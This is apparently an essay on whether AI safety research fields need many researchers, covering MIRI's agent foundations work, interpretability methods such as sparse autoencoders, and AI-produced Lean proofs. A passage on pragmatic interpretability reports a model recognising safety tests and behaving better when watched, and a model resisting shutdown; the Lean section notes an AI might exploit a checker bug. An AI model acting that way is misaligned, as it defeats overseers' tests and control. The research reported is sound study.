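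For several years, MIRI limited such exchanges by keeping much of its research secret, for fear of helping people build dangerous AI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) writes that secret research is probably much slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, though some people at MIRI disagreed. Demski planned to publish more and to open some research calls to anyone. If Demski is right about secrecy, MIRI's researchers had fewer effective colleagues than the size of the field suggested. But this view of secrecy is one participant's impression, and nobody can compare the secret work with what the same people would have done in public.

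### Critics from outside

Gillen and Harwood could refute a theorem with a calculation, but this method can't show that a definition of an agent is the wrong one. The field's harshest outside critics have mostly questioned its choice of problems and concepts.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds AI safety research, published a review of MIRI's work after its advisers and outside academics had read MIRI's papers. The foundation compared the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the research agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other work it might support. It still gave MIRI $500,000.

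That verdict did not cover logical induction, which came out the same month. In 2017, the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. The change suggests that the first critics had judged the papers they saw and were open to better ones. But the second review was one expert's opinion, and it does not show that logical induction will make AI safer.

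Philosophers raised a different kind of objection to functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI presented in 2017. Under the theory, agents should choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the mind of anyone who predicts them. An agent who wants to deter blackmail should therefore refuse to pay, because blackmailers who can predict a refusal have no reason to threaten. Applying the theory requires working out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no full account of how to do that.

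The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed "Functional Decision Theory", by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for an academic journal. The journal rejected the paper, and Schwarz published his objections on his blog in 2018. One was that someone who has already received a blackmail threat gains nothing from being the kind of person who seldom receives one. Schwarz thought it was a mistake to refuse to pay a small sum if paying would prevent a much greater harm.

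William MacAskill, another philosopher, sharpened this objection in 2019 with an example of two boxes. Taking the right box costs $100, and taking the left box is free. A predictor who errs only once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that you would take the right. She has left a note saying she predicted this, so you know the bomb is there. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box. MacAskill also argued that there is often no fact about which mathematical function a physical object computes, which would leave the theory's advice undefined.

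Defenders reply that the example should be judged as it stood before the prediction was made. Somebody who always takes the left-hand box saves $100 in nearly every case and dies in one case in a trillion trillion. At $10 million per life, that risk costs far less than a billionth of a cent. Demski replied in the discussion that the theory was partly vague by design, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to introduce a family of theories without committing to all the details.

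The two sides disagree about whether to evaluate a general policy or a single choice by someone who can already see the bomb. Both agree on the arithmetic, so a proof cannot settle the question, and neither can an experiment. Philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades without agreeing, and another hundred critics might not change that. But those critics could still find consequences of the theory that its proponents had missed, as MacAskill did. Collaboration with an academic philosopher, Ben Levinstein, also brought the theory a wider audience. The *Journal of Philosophy* published his article on it with Soares in 2020.

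### How far researchers share definitions

Each agenda in agent foundations tends to have its own definitions. Altair warns in *About this wiki* that most researchers would accept very few statements about the field unchanged. The three people on the learning-theoretic agenda can build on infra-Bayesianism and check one another's work, but an outsider has to learn a lot of unfamiliar mathematics before joining in. Outsiders to Mochizuki's work faced the same obstacle on a much larger scale.

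Researchers have begun to use some of each other's definitions. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, written as an exercise in understanding Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem, proves it again using information theory. The original proof used diagrams of which variables depend on which. The new proof is shorter, though the diagrams are better suited to working with causes. Someone who prefers information theory can now check the theorem without learning a new notation.

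Wentworth and Eisenstat developed closely related ideas, natural latents and condensation, in different notation, and it took other researchers to establish the connection. Any natural latent gives a simple condensation, and a condensation gives natural latents in a somewhat weaker sense. The theorem that two natural latents are functions of each other is a special case of a theorem about condensations.

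Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets alone, and they later became the basis of his work with five co-authors, including Eisenstat, on factored space models. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* groups that work with natural latents and condensation in one agenda, which has 1 to 10 FTE in total.

These connections are recent and concentrated in one part of the field, the study of which concepts different minds will share. There is less evidence that researchers working on decision theory or infra-Bayesianism depend on the same definitions. In the network model, agent foundations may consist of one growing cluster and several smaller ones.

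### What happened when MIRI closed its programme

Agent foundations depended heavily on one organisation, MIRI, which made this research its focus in 2013 and later lost confidence in it. MIRI (2024) dated the start of its retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021. At the end of June 2024, Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team left MIRI to work independently.

MIRI (2024) praised the team's work but said the separation happened because Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results soon enough, given how fast AI was advancing. The organisation had considered refocusing the team or hosting it as an independent group with its own funds, but decided against both. The team separated from MIRI because its sponsor changed its mind, not because it had shrunk below a minimum size.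 The branching model leaves out this kind of common shock.

The closure reduced the time for research even before it took effect. Demski spent much of the first half of 2024 on discussions about the team's future, and then on grant applications and job searches. A month after leaving, Demski had no funding and had begun asking readers for monthly donations, but was still working on "tiling", the question of when an agent that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve properties such as safety. In *Understanding trust*, a later funding proposal, Demski noted that tiling had once been a main topic of MIRI's programme.

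Former members did not immediately form a new group. In comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), someone helping the team wrote that it had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Supporters set up an organisation called AFFINE on behalf of several former members, but it received relatively little money, and individuals kept applying for funds separately. Some commenters thought that this might be healthier than staying at an organisation that no longer believed in the work, and that researchers should be free to follow their own agendas.

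The main lines of research survived. Demski continued with tiling, and Eisenstat completed the theory of condensation. Theory is easier to continue after a closure than experimental work, because theorists can take all their work with them, while an interpretability team that lost its employer might also lose access to the models it was studying. But the people who carried on were already trained, so two years of survival doesn't show whether the field can produce successors. Newcomers now have to learn from Dovetail, from short residencies or from independent researchers with uncertain incomes. According to McAleese's list, the closure removed 10 FTE, more than all the remaining agent foundations organisations have combined.

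### Whether the field should grow

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, hopes for a much larger field, and suggests that as many researchers as there were nuclear physicists or cosmologists might learn enough about agents to get humanity safely through the development of powerful AI. Altair argues that the answers already follow from what people know, as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms, so researchers lack understanding rather than data. Alan Turing, for example, worked out what computers can and cannot do before anyone had built a modern one.

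The comparison with nuclear physics partly weakens this argument. Nuclear physicists did get the first reactor to work on the first attempt, as Altair says, but only after measuring how neutrons behave in uranium and graphite and building many smaller test piles. Cosmologists can't experiment on the universe, but they can observe it with telescopes. Both fields had many theorists and a steady supply of measurements, so their success doesn't show what the theorists would have achieved without the measurements.

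Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, doubts that recruiting more people in the usual way would help. In Wentworth's example, one newcomer spends months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to policy work. Another chooses an easy problem, gets tangible results and wins more funding, whether or not the results matter. Newcomers may also turn away from a hard problem within seconds because they see nowhere to start, then find reasons why an easier one is worth solving.

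Suppose that 20 of 100 newcomers choose hard problems and 80 choose easy ones. After a year, one in ten of the first group and six in ten of the second have results, and funders keep only those people. That leaves 2 people on hard problems and 48 on easy ones, so the share working on hard problems falls from 20 to 4 per cent, even if those problems are the important ones. But with 200 newcomers, 4 people would remain on hard problems. Selection makes recruitment inefficient, but it doesn't make growth useless unless the larger crowd also draws away money or attention.

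Wentworth recommends recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and giving them a community mostly separate from the rest of AI safety. That separation could protect unpopular ideas from fashion, but the community could also develop a shared blind spot, as the Italian geometers did.

Reviewers on LessWrong later disagreed about the argument. One found the description of newcomers turning away from hard problems insightful. Another objected that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of participants in a major training programme. This reviewer also argued that much of what Wentworth calls avoiding hard problems is a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, and says the selection model would also apply if the easy problems were the right ones. The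 model therefore explains how a field could come to work on the wrong problems, but does not show that this one has.

The field's size fits Wentworth's account, but it fits other explanations equally well. McAleese estimates that the number of people in technical AI safety grew by 21 per cent a year, while agent foundations lost its largest employer. Newcomers may have avoided agent foundations because it is hard, because it offers few jobs, or because they considered experiments on existing models more useful.

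The most detailed reply to Altair was a comment longer than the post. The commenter argued that agent foundations lacks experiments, not people. Elegant mathematics is mostly remembered when it later proved useful, though far more of it never did, so elegance is a poor sign that a theory describes the world. Researchers could test their theories on humans or on current AI models. If a theory doesn't apply to either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about future AI. Computation may also be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat mathematical definition, which would make Turing's success a poor guide to the study of agents.

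Another commenter replied that many central concepts, such as Einstein's account of simultaneity and the theory of information, came from thought and mathematics, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that these theories became accepted because people later compared them with observations. The critic seems right about physics, but the commenter is right that the concepts often came first. Einstein did not need an experiment of his own in 1905, though he was explaining a conflict that other people's experiments had helped to create.

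Altair narrowed the disagreement by explaining that "experiments" had meant activities such as training a neural network, not every form of contact with reality. Altair worries constantly about whether assumptions match the world and intends to test any theory that makes strong claims, but after more than three years does not yet have one. This is reasonable for early research, but it makes the field very hard to evaluate, because outsiders cannot distinguish a programme that needs more time from one that will never succeed.

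More people and more experiments would solve different problems. More critics can find false theorems, and more theorists can discover that two formalisms describe the same thing. Numerical searches already serve as experiments of a kind, and one exposed the mistake about resampling. But they test whether a theorem follows from its definitions, not whether real minds have natural latents. If everyone in the field relies on the same mistaken picture of an agent, ten times as many researchers might not correct it.

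A few tests of the second kind exist. One commenter on Altair's post had predicted from Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of learning, that language models without special training would be fairly good at continuing sequences generated by random programs. The commenter reported that they were, but called the connection to the theory loose. Shallow Review's list for natural abstractions also includes the Platonic representation hypothesis, a proposal by machine learning researchers that different neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways. Natural latents would gain a great deal of support if separately trained networks had concepts that translate into one another as the theorems predict. To find out, somebody would have to look inside the networks, as interpretability researchers do.

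## Interpretability: what an experimental field gains from numbers

A language model turns each word or word fragment it reads into a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. Each layer of the model updates the list, and the last one yields a prediction of the next word. A single activation seldom means anything on its own, because it may respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, patterns across many activations that each correspond to one recognisable thing, such as legal terminology. Their best-known tool since 2023 is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild the activations **x** from a few features out of a very long list:

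**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ.

Each **d** is the pattern for one feature, and each *z* is how active that feature is. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of active features, so nearly every *z* is zero for any one word.

### From a language model to a circuit diagram

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic went further in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and drew diagrams of how features combine to produce a particular output. For example, when a model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it completes the acronym with "DAG". The diagram shows three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features for saying the first letter of its word, and all three lead to a feature for saying "DAG".

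Ameisen and colleagues began by running the model on a large amount of text and storing the activations of every layer. They do not say how much space this took, but *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for similar work at Google DeepMind. Activations from one place in a 9-billion-parameter model, recorded over 8 billion words or word fragments, fill about 100 tebibytes, roughly what a hundred laptops can hold.

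The next stage was to train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that is trained to imitate the layers' computation rather than reconstruct their contents. The largest had 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of training one for Google's Gemma 2 models, which anyone can download. The 2-billion-parameter model would need about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, and the 9-billion-parameter model about 3,844 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the totals are $630 and $11,500. A student might be able to pay the first sum and a small grant would cover the second, but few projects succeed with their first training run. The programming is also harder than for simpler transcoders, because the chips have to exchange far more data.

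Once the transcoder exists, computing a diagram for one prompt takes fairly little computation, but reading it is slow. The full diagram can have millions of connections. Software removes about nine tenths of the features while losing about a fifth of the behaviour they explain, which still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then work through these in an interactive display the team built, and group related features by hand. They often misread the features. Even in simple addition, where they could check every case, the team at first thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5.

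Finally, the researchers strengthened or suppressed features to see whether the model changed as the diagram implied. The diagram's predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for those many layers later.

*Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors, eight of them core contributors. Its statement of contributions has separate headings for method development, infrastructure, the display, case studies and writing. Most of these jobs don't exist when two people prove a theorem. The authors also thank 35 people for comments on a draft, including six of *Gemma Scope*'s ten authors, who worked for a competitor. Equipment may explain why the team was so large, but it doesn't explain why they wanted more critics than co-authors. Theorists also look for critics outside their own group.

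None of this sets a sharp minimum. A group with less money for computing can train a smaller transcoder and get a coarser picture, and Ameisen and colleagues expect even diagrams made from a model's raw neurons to yield plenty of insights.

### Costs that one group pays for everyone

Researchers can copy the results of the most expensive stages instead of repeating them. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 sparse autoencoders, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. They used over a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, 200 times the 100 tebibytes mentioned above. Anyone can download the autoencoders for free. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released a successor for the newer Gemma 3 models, which required storing about 110 petabytes.

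With these releases, as with a rented instrument, any minimum size applies to the field and not to each group. Trained features are even easier to share than a telescope, since a thousand people can use them at the same time. But very few organisations supply them. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team made the second release although it had already given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. If the team had skipped the release, no student could have produced a substitute.

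Other tools reduce the need for engineers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws circuit diagrams for popular open models. Participants in a fellowship programme led the project with a group called Decode Research. The diagrams appear on Neuronpedia, a public website where visitors can also search features by description and see how turning a feature up changes a model's output. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page offers the features of the largest Gemma 3 model, which few people could run at home.

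Interpretability researchers can struggle just to run the model they want to study. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61 per cent of those since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40 per cent on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25. Much stronger open models were available by then, but a model with 530 billion parameters takes up a terabyte of chip memory. The team of 20 built a service that keeps large models loaded on shared machines. A researcher describes an experiment in a few lines of code, such as setting three neurons to a high value and recording the next word, and sends only this description. The service makes the changes while the model runs and returns the result, so many researchers can share one copy of the model.

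*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) shows how much two researchers can do with such help. The pair, at the Technical University of Denmark, wanted to find out which autoencoder features can steer a model towards a topic. They took their features from *Gemma Scope* and their topics from the tags on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They wrote the code on a computer with an RTX 4090, a graphics card made for video games, and most of their experiments take less than a day on a single H100 machine.

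A slightly larger team can train its own autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a paper with six authors, used about 12 hours on one A100, an older data-centre chip, to train each autoencoder. At that rate, training three designs, each with three control versions, at five levels of sparsity would occupy one chip for a month.

| Work | Authors | Main requirement |
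|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | 27 | An estimated 210 to 3,844 H100 hours to train one transcoder on an open model |
| Remote access to large models | 20 | Machines that keep the models loaded for many users |
| *Gemma Scope* | 10 | Over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and about 20 pebibytes of storage |
| Autoencoders with random controls | 6 | About 12 hours on one A100 for each autoencoder |
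| Steering with new labels | 2 | Under a day on one H100 machine for most datasets, plus *Gemma Scope* |

Jørgensen and Hansen are a small team in a large field. They used features made by ten people at Google DeepMind and a model made by many more. Sharing has limits, because outsiders can look inside a model only if its developer releases the weights or gives them access, and companies keep their strongest models to themselves. When researchers all use the same few models and feature sets, they can also mistake a peculiarity of Gemma 2 for a fact about neural networks, just as critics from one school of thought can all miss the same error, however many of them there are.

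### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In January 2025, 29 authors from AI companies, non-profits and universities published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), which listed the field's unsolved conceptual and practical problems. Over the next two years, other researchers tested whether the field's most popular tool worked as well as researchers had hoped.

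In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting a concept in a text and of steering a model to write about it. They used 500 concepts for each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. One of the simple methods, difference in means, averages the activations over 72 texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over 72 that do not. Researchers can look for the resulting pattern in the model's activations on other texts, or add it to the activations to steer the model. At the prices given in *AxBench*, the training texts for 500 concepts cost less than $5.

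A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one with any zero scores 0, so a method cannot score well by making the model repeat a word like "baseball" endlessly. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by retraining it. For detection, difference in means was among the best methods. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

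*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a text has some property. When data were plentiful and balanced, adding classifiers built on autoencoder features to a set of ordinary ones slightly lowered performance. This result alone is weak evidence against autoencoders, because a good set of features should arguably help most when data are scarce or misleading.

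Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can tell a good autoencoder from a bad one. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the version where some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of the features it has learned are wrong.

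They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. If the usual tests measured what training had discovered, these versions should have done badly. Instead, they scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and classification (0.69 compared with 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 compared with 0.72). However, not all of these versions were strictly random. One control that almost matched full training let each pattern move until its cosine similarity to the random starting pattern fell to 0.8, so up to 36 per cent of the pattern's squared length could come from training. Because that leaves considerable room for learning, the experiment is strong evidence against the tests but weaker evidence that trained autoencoders have learned nothing.

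Jørgensen and Hansen defended autoencoders. Where *AxBench* had relied on language models' descriptions of features, they matched features to Stack Exchange tags and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Autoencoders then came close to a standard retraining method, though a plain request to the model still worked better. But Wu and colleagues had started from a long list of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and topics. Their result shows that some features steer well once somebody finds them, but it does not help a user whose topic has no such feature.

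The episode also shows how a shared tool can spread a weakness. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, *AxBench* used the autoencoders whose features already had descriptions on Neuronpedia, which were not the sparsest ones. The field therefore judged autoencoders that had been chosen partly because their features were already labelled.

By October 2026 there were enough studies for Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) to review 138 of them in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They found that many apparent contradictions come from researchers measuring different things. A feature can match its description, predict a property or change the output when someone edits it, even if the model doesn't use it in the way researchers suppose. Results also depend on the baseline. Autoencoder classifiers looked good beside one simple baseline but much less good once researchers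 added a stronger one.

The field benefited from having many researchers. Within two years, independent groups had built a common test, exposed the weaknesses of autoencoders, partly rehabilitated them and worked out why their results differed. Most of these groups needed little money. A field of eight people could hardly have done all this while also developing the tool. But the critics arrived after much work had gone into autoencoders, and having more researchers had not produced the right test any sooner.

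### Pragmatic interpretability and the reply to it

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar verdict about its own work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would now choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on concrete tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mainly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. In hindsight, its members thought the first six months had taught them little about whether the approach would work, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be. They learned more from tasks that the method could fail. For instance, they had expected autoencoder classifiers to cope better with unfamiliar data, which mostly proved false.

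Nanda and colleagues still consider autoencoders good for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Researchers have used them and similar tools to find that models represent which people and places they have learned facts about, and that they sometimes plan ahead. But the team thought these discoveries did not justify how much effort the field was putting in.

Their main example comes from a team of five at Anthropic under Jack Lindsey, a core contributor to *Circuit Tracing*. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team took the model's activations and subtracted a pattern associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda and colleagues concede that the pattern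 might have contained something that encouraged bad behaviour, though they doubt it.

A method that needs only two prompts takes almost no setup, so the pragmatic turn could lower the minimum size of an interpretability group. Nanda and colleagues recommend simple methods to outsiders partly because these take less computing. In one investigation, they read a model's written reasoning and changed its instructions, and this explained why it had resisted being shut down. The remaining barrier is access to the models. Lindsey's group of five could alter Sonnet 4.5 because they worked for the company that had built it.

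Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in a personal capacity. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares pragmatic methods to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which may reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters if future AI differs greatly from present models.

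Gao also argues that the ambitious programme has a way to measure progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. At 64 channels per head, that is more than 1,500 channels, and the circuit left out another large part of the network. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new models to have few connections instead of explaining an existing one. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of.

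One commenter doubted that "full understanding" is a coherent aim, since no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. It can also be hard to tell what part of a network does by disabling it, because other parts may compensate. Gao's answer that a field can advance with imperfect measures is sensible, but it applies equally to reconstruction error, the measure that misled Google DeepMind. Gao's tests are better because they check whether the explanation can replace the model.

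The pragmatists also have critics on the other side. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that demanding results within ten years discourages such work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that projects will survive because they beat a simple baseline, whether or not they explain anything. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the greatest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to continue it. But they think too many people already prefer it.

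A large field can pursue both approaches without settling this argument. Google DeepMind can pursue one and OpenAI the other, while Goodfire, a company, argues in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that frontier systems can become understandable by design. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on the pragmatic agenda, a small part of the field. Agent foundations had no comparable spread of employers when MIRI closed its programme. Having more researchers lets a field pursue several approaches at once, as Zollman's models suggest it should when a problem is hard. Size helps less if everyone chooses the same approach, and Nanda and colleagues report that discoveries are now much easier to make in new topics, such as models that reason at length before answering, than in work on autoencoders.

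### Theorists within interpretability

The experiments rest on a few theoretical ideas, and developing those ideas took much less equipment. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly perpendicular. In 100 dimensions, only 100 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Suppose 20 of 3,200 random features are active with strength 1. Measuring one of them gives its own strength plus interference from the other 19, with a typical size of 0.1 × √19, or 0.44. If all 3,200 were active, the interference would be about 5.7, much larger than the feature's own strength. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, which is why researchers use autoencoders to look for sparse features.

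Researchers at Anthropic developed the superposition hypothesis in 2022 by training networks with only a few neurons. In *Interpretability Dreams*, a short single-author essay, Olah (2023) then explained why the field should resolve superposition before pursuing its other goals. Much of the later spending on autoencoders follows from that priority.

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a network does. Atticus Geiger and three co-authors applied it to neural networks in 2021. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and stores the sum in a certain group of neurons. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activity of those neurons with their activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the researcher is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A theory of this kind defines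 what counts as an explanation, which experimenters can't settle with any amount of computing.

Passing such a test is not conclusive. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and others in which copying activity changed the answer as predicted, but through a route the network did not normally use. One part of the copied pattern carried the information but had no effect on the output. Another part affected the output but was normally inactive, and the edit connected the two. As often happens in philosophy, a clever counterexample showed that a definition or test needed more work.

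Singular learning theory is older than either idea and owes most to one person, the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Statisticians compare models partly by a penalty for complexity. After *n* observations, the quantity they want to be small is approximately

*nL* + *λ* log *n*,

where *L* is the average error of the best-fitting model and *λ* measures complexity. In ordinary models, *λ* is half the number of parameters. Watanabe showed that it can be smaller when many settings of the parameters fit equally well, as they do in neural networks. For example, suppose a model predicts *y* as *a* × *b* × *x*, but *x* has no effect on *y*. Any setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is then correct, and *λ* is ½ instead of 1, as if the model had one parameter instead of two. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others now use the theory to study how the structure of a network changes during training.

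These theorists are part of the wider interpretability field. Geiger is also an author of *AxBench*, and Geiger, Murfet and Hoogland all contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Small groups can do the theory, as in agent foundations, but interpretability has hundreds of experimenters who can apply it, and a mistaken concept can waste the time of all of them. Agent foundations, by contrast, has few people available to test its concepts on real systems.

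The shared tools could narrow that gap. Two theorists who wanted to know whether two networks share natural latents could now download features for both and look for matches on a single chip. But Korznikov and colleagues note that autoencoders are sensitive to their random starting values, so even two autoencoders trained on the same network may learn different features. If the two networks' features didn't match, the theorists would not know whether the theory was wrong or the autoencoders had divided the activations incorrectly.

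## Whether AI systems can replace colleagues and critics

People in a theoretical field find one another's errors, discuss unfinished ideas and continue work others began. If AI systems can do some of this, a field may need fewer people. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where AI systems solved many major open problems in 2026 and mathematicians debated in detail what was left for people to do.

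### Checking a proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 per cent (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. Six mathematicians needed about three years to check Perelman's 70 pages, so human critics could not have kept up with a release of this size.

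About 45 per cent of the papers came with some code for the proof assistant Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena. Lean rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign, even if the proof convinces a reader.

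Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. They also describe a 62-page paper on whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the release that no one had confirmed at the time. When papers build on one another this quickly, a mistake in one can spread to others before a human critic has finished reading it.

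Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 one of Anthropic's internal models wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, producing 13 million lines of code in 11 days. The model followed a 1995 account of the argument by Wiles and Taylor. Lean would not have accepted the step that Wiles could not justify to his referee in 1993. But the model started from the repaired proof, so its success does not show that it could have made the repair.

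Individual theorists can now check their own work this way. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a result. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) adds that Lean lets people who have never met work together, because they don't have to take one another's proofs on trust. A newcomer without a reputation could contribute a theorem to agent foundations without first persuading one of its few experts to spend a week checking the proof.

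The proof assistant Lean would very probably have caught the false theorem about resampling, because it would have rejected the step that misused the approximation. In the error-finding model, a proof assistant replaces any number of critics who look only for faulty steps, even in a field with one researcher.

Theorists who check proofs by computer need some equipment. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company gave him temporary access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few theorists will need that much. Lean has also had at least one bug that could let a false proof through, and an AI system under pressure to produce a proof might exploit another. The Xena post still treats Lean code as important evidence, provided somebody tests AI-generated code first.

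### Checking what the proof is about

A proof assistant confirms that a conclusion follows from certain definitions, but it cannot tell whether the definitions mean what their author intended. The Xena post illustrates this with a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3,

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although nobody will be able to prove it.

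An expert would notice this mistake at once, but how much the expert must read varies greatly between theorems. One of the most important results in OpenAI's release concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked. By contrast, the company Axiom recently proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. To be sure what Axiom proved, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have done so.

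For about 38 of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, the code does not state or prove the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI did not claim that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

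The strongest evidence that the definitions in the classification of finite simple groups are right is that the proof works. The theorem lists every such group, so if someone had defined one of the exceptional groups incorrectly, the list would omit a real group and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This reasoning depends on mathematicians already knowing the correct list.

In November 2026, five physicists and mathematicians had to judge definitions in a more difficult case, a Lean proof by OpenAI that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They devised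 stronger tests, which the submission passed. They write that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, so the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Lean does not check attribution either, and they found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

Five people did this within about a month, so judging definitions seems to require a few of the right experts rather than a large community. But they had something to compare the definitions with, because physicists had used Yang–Mills theory for decades and knew what it should look like. Earlier that month, Douglas and colleagues had described their task as making sure the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

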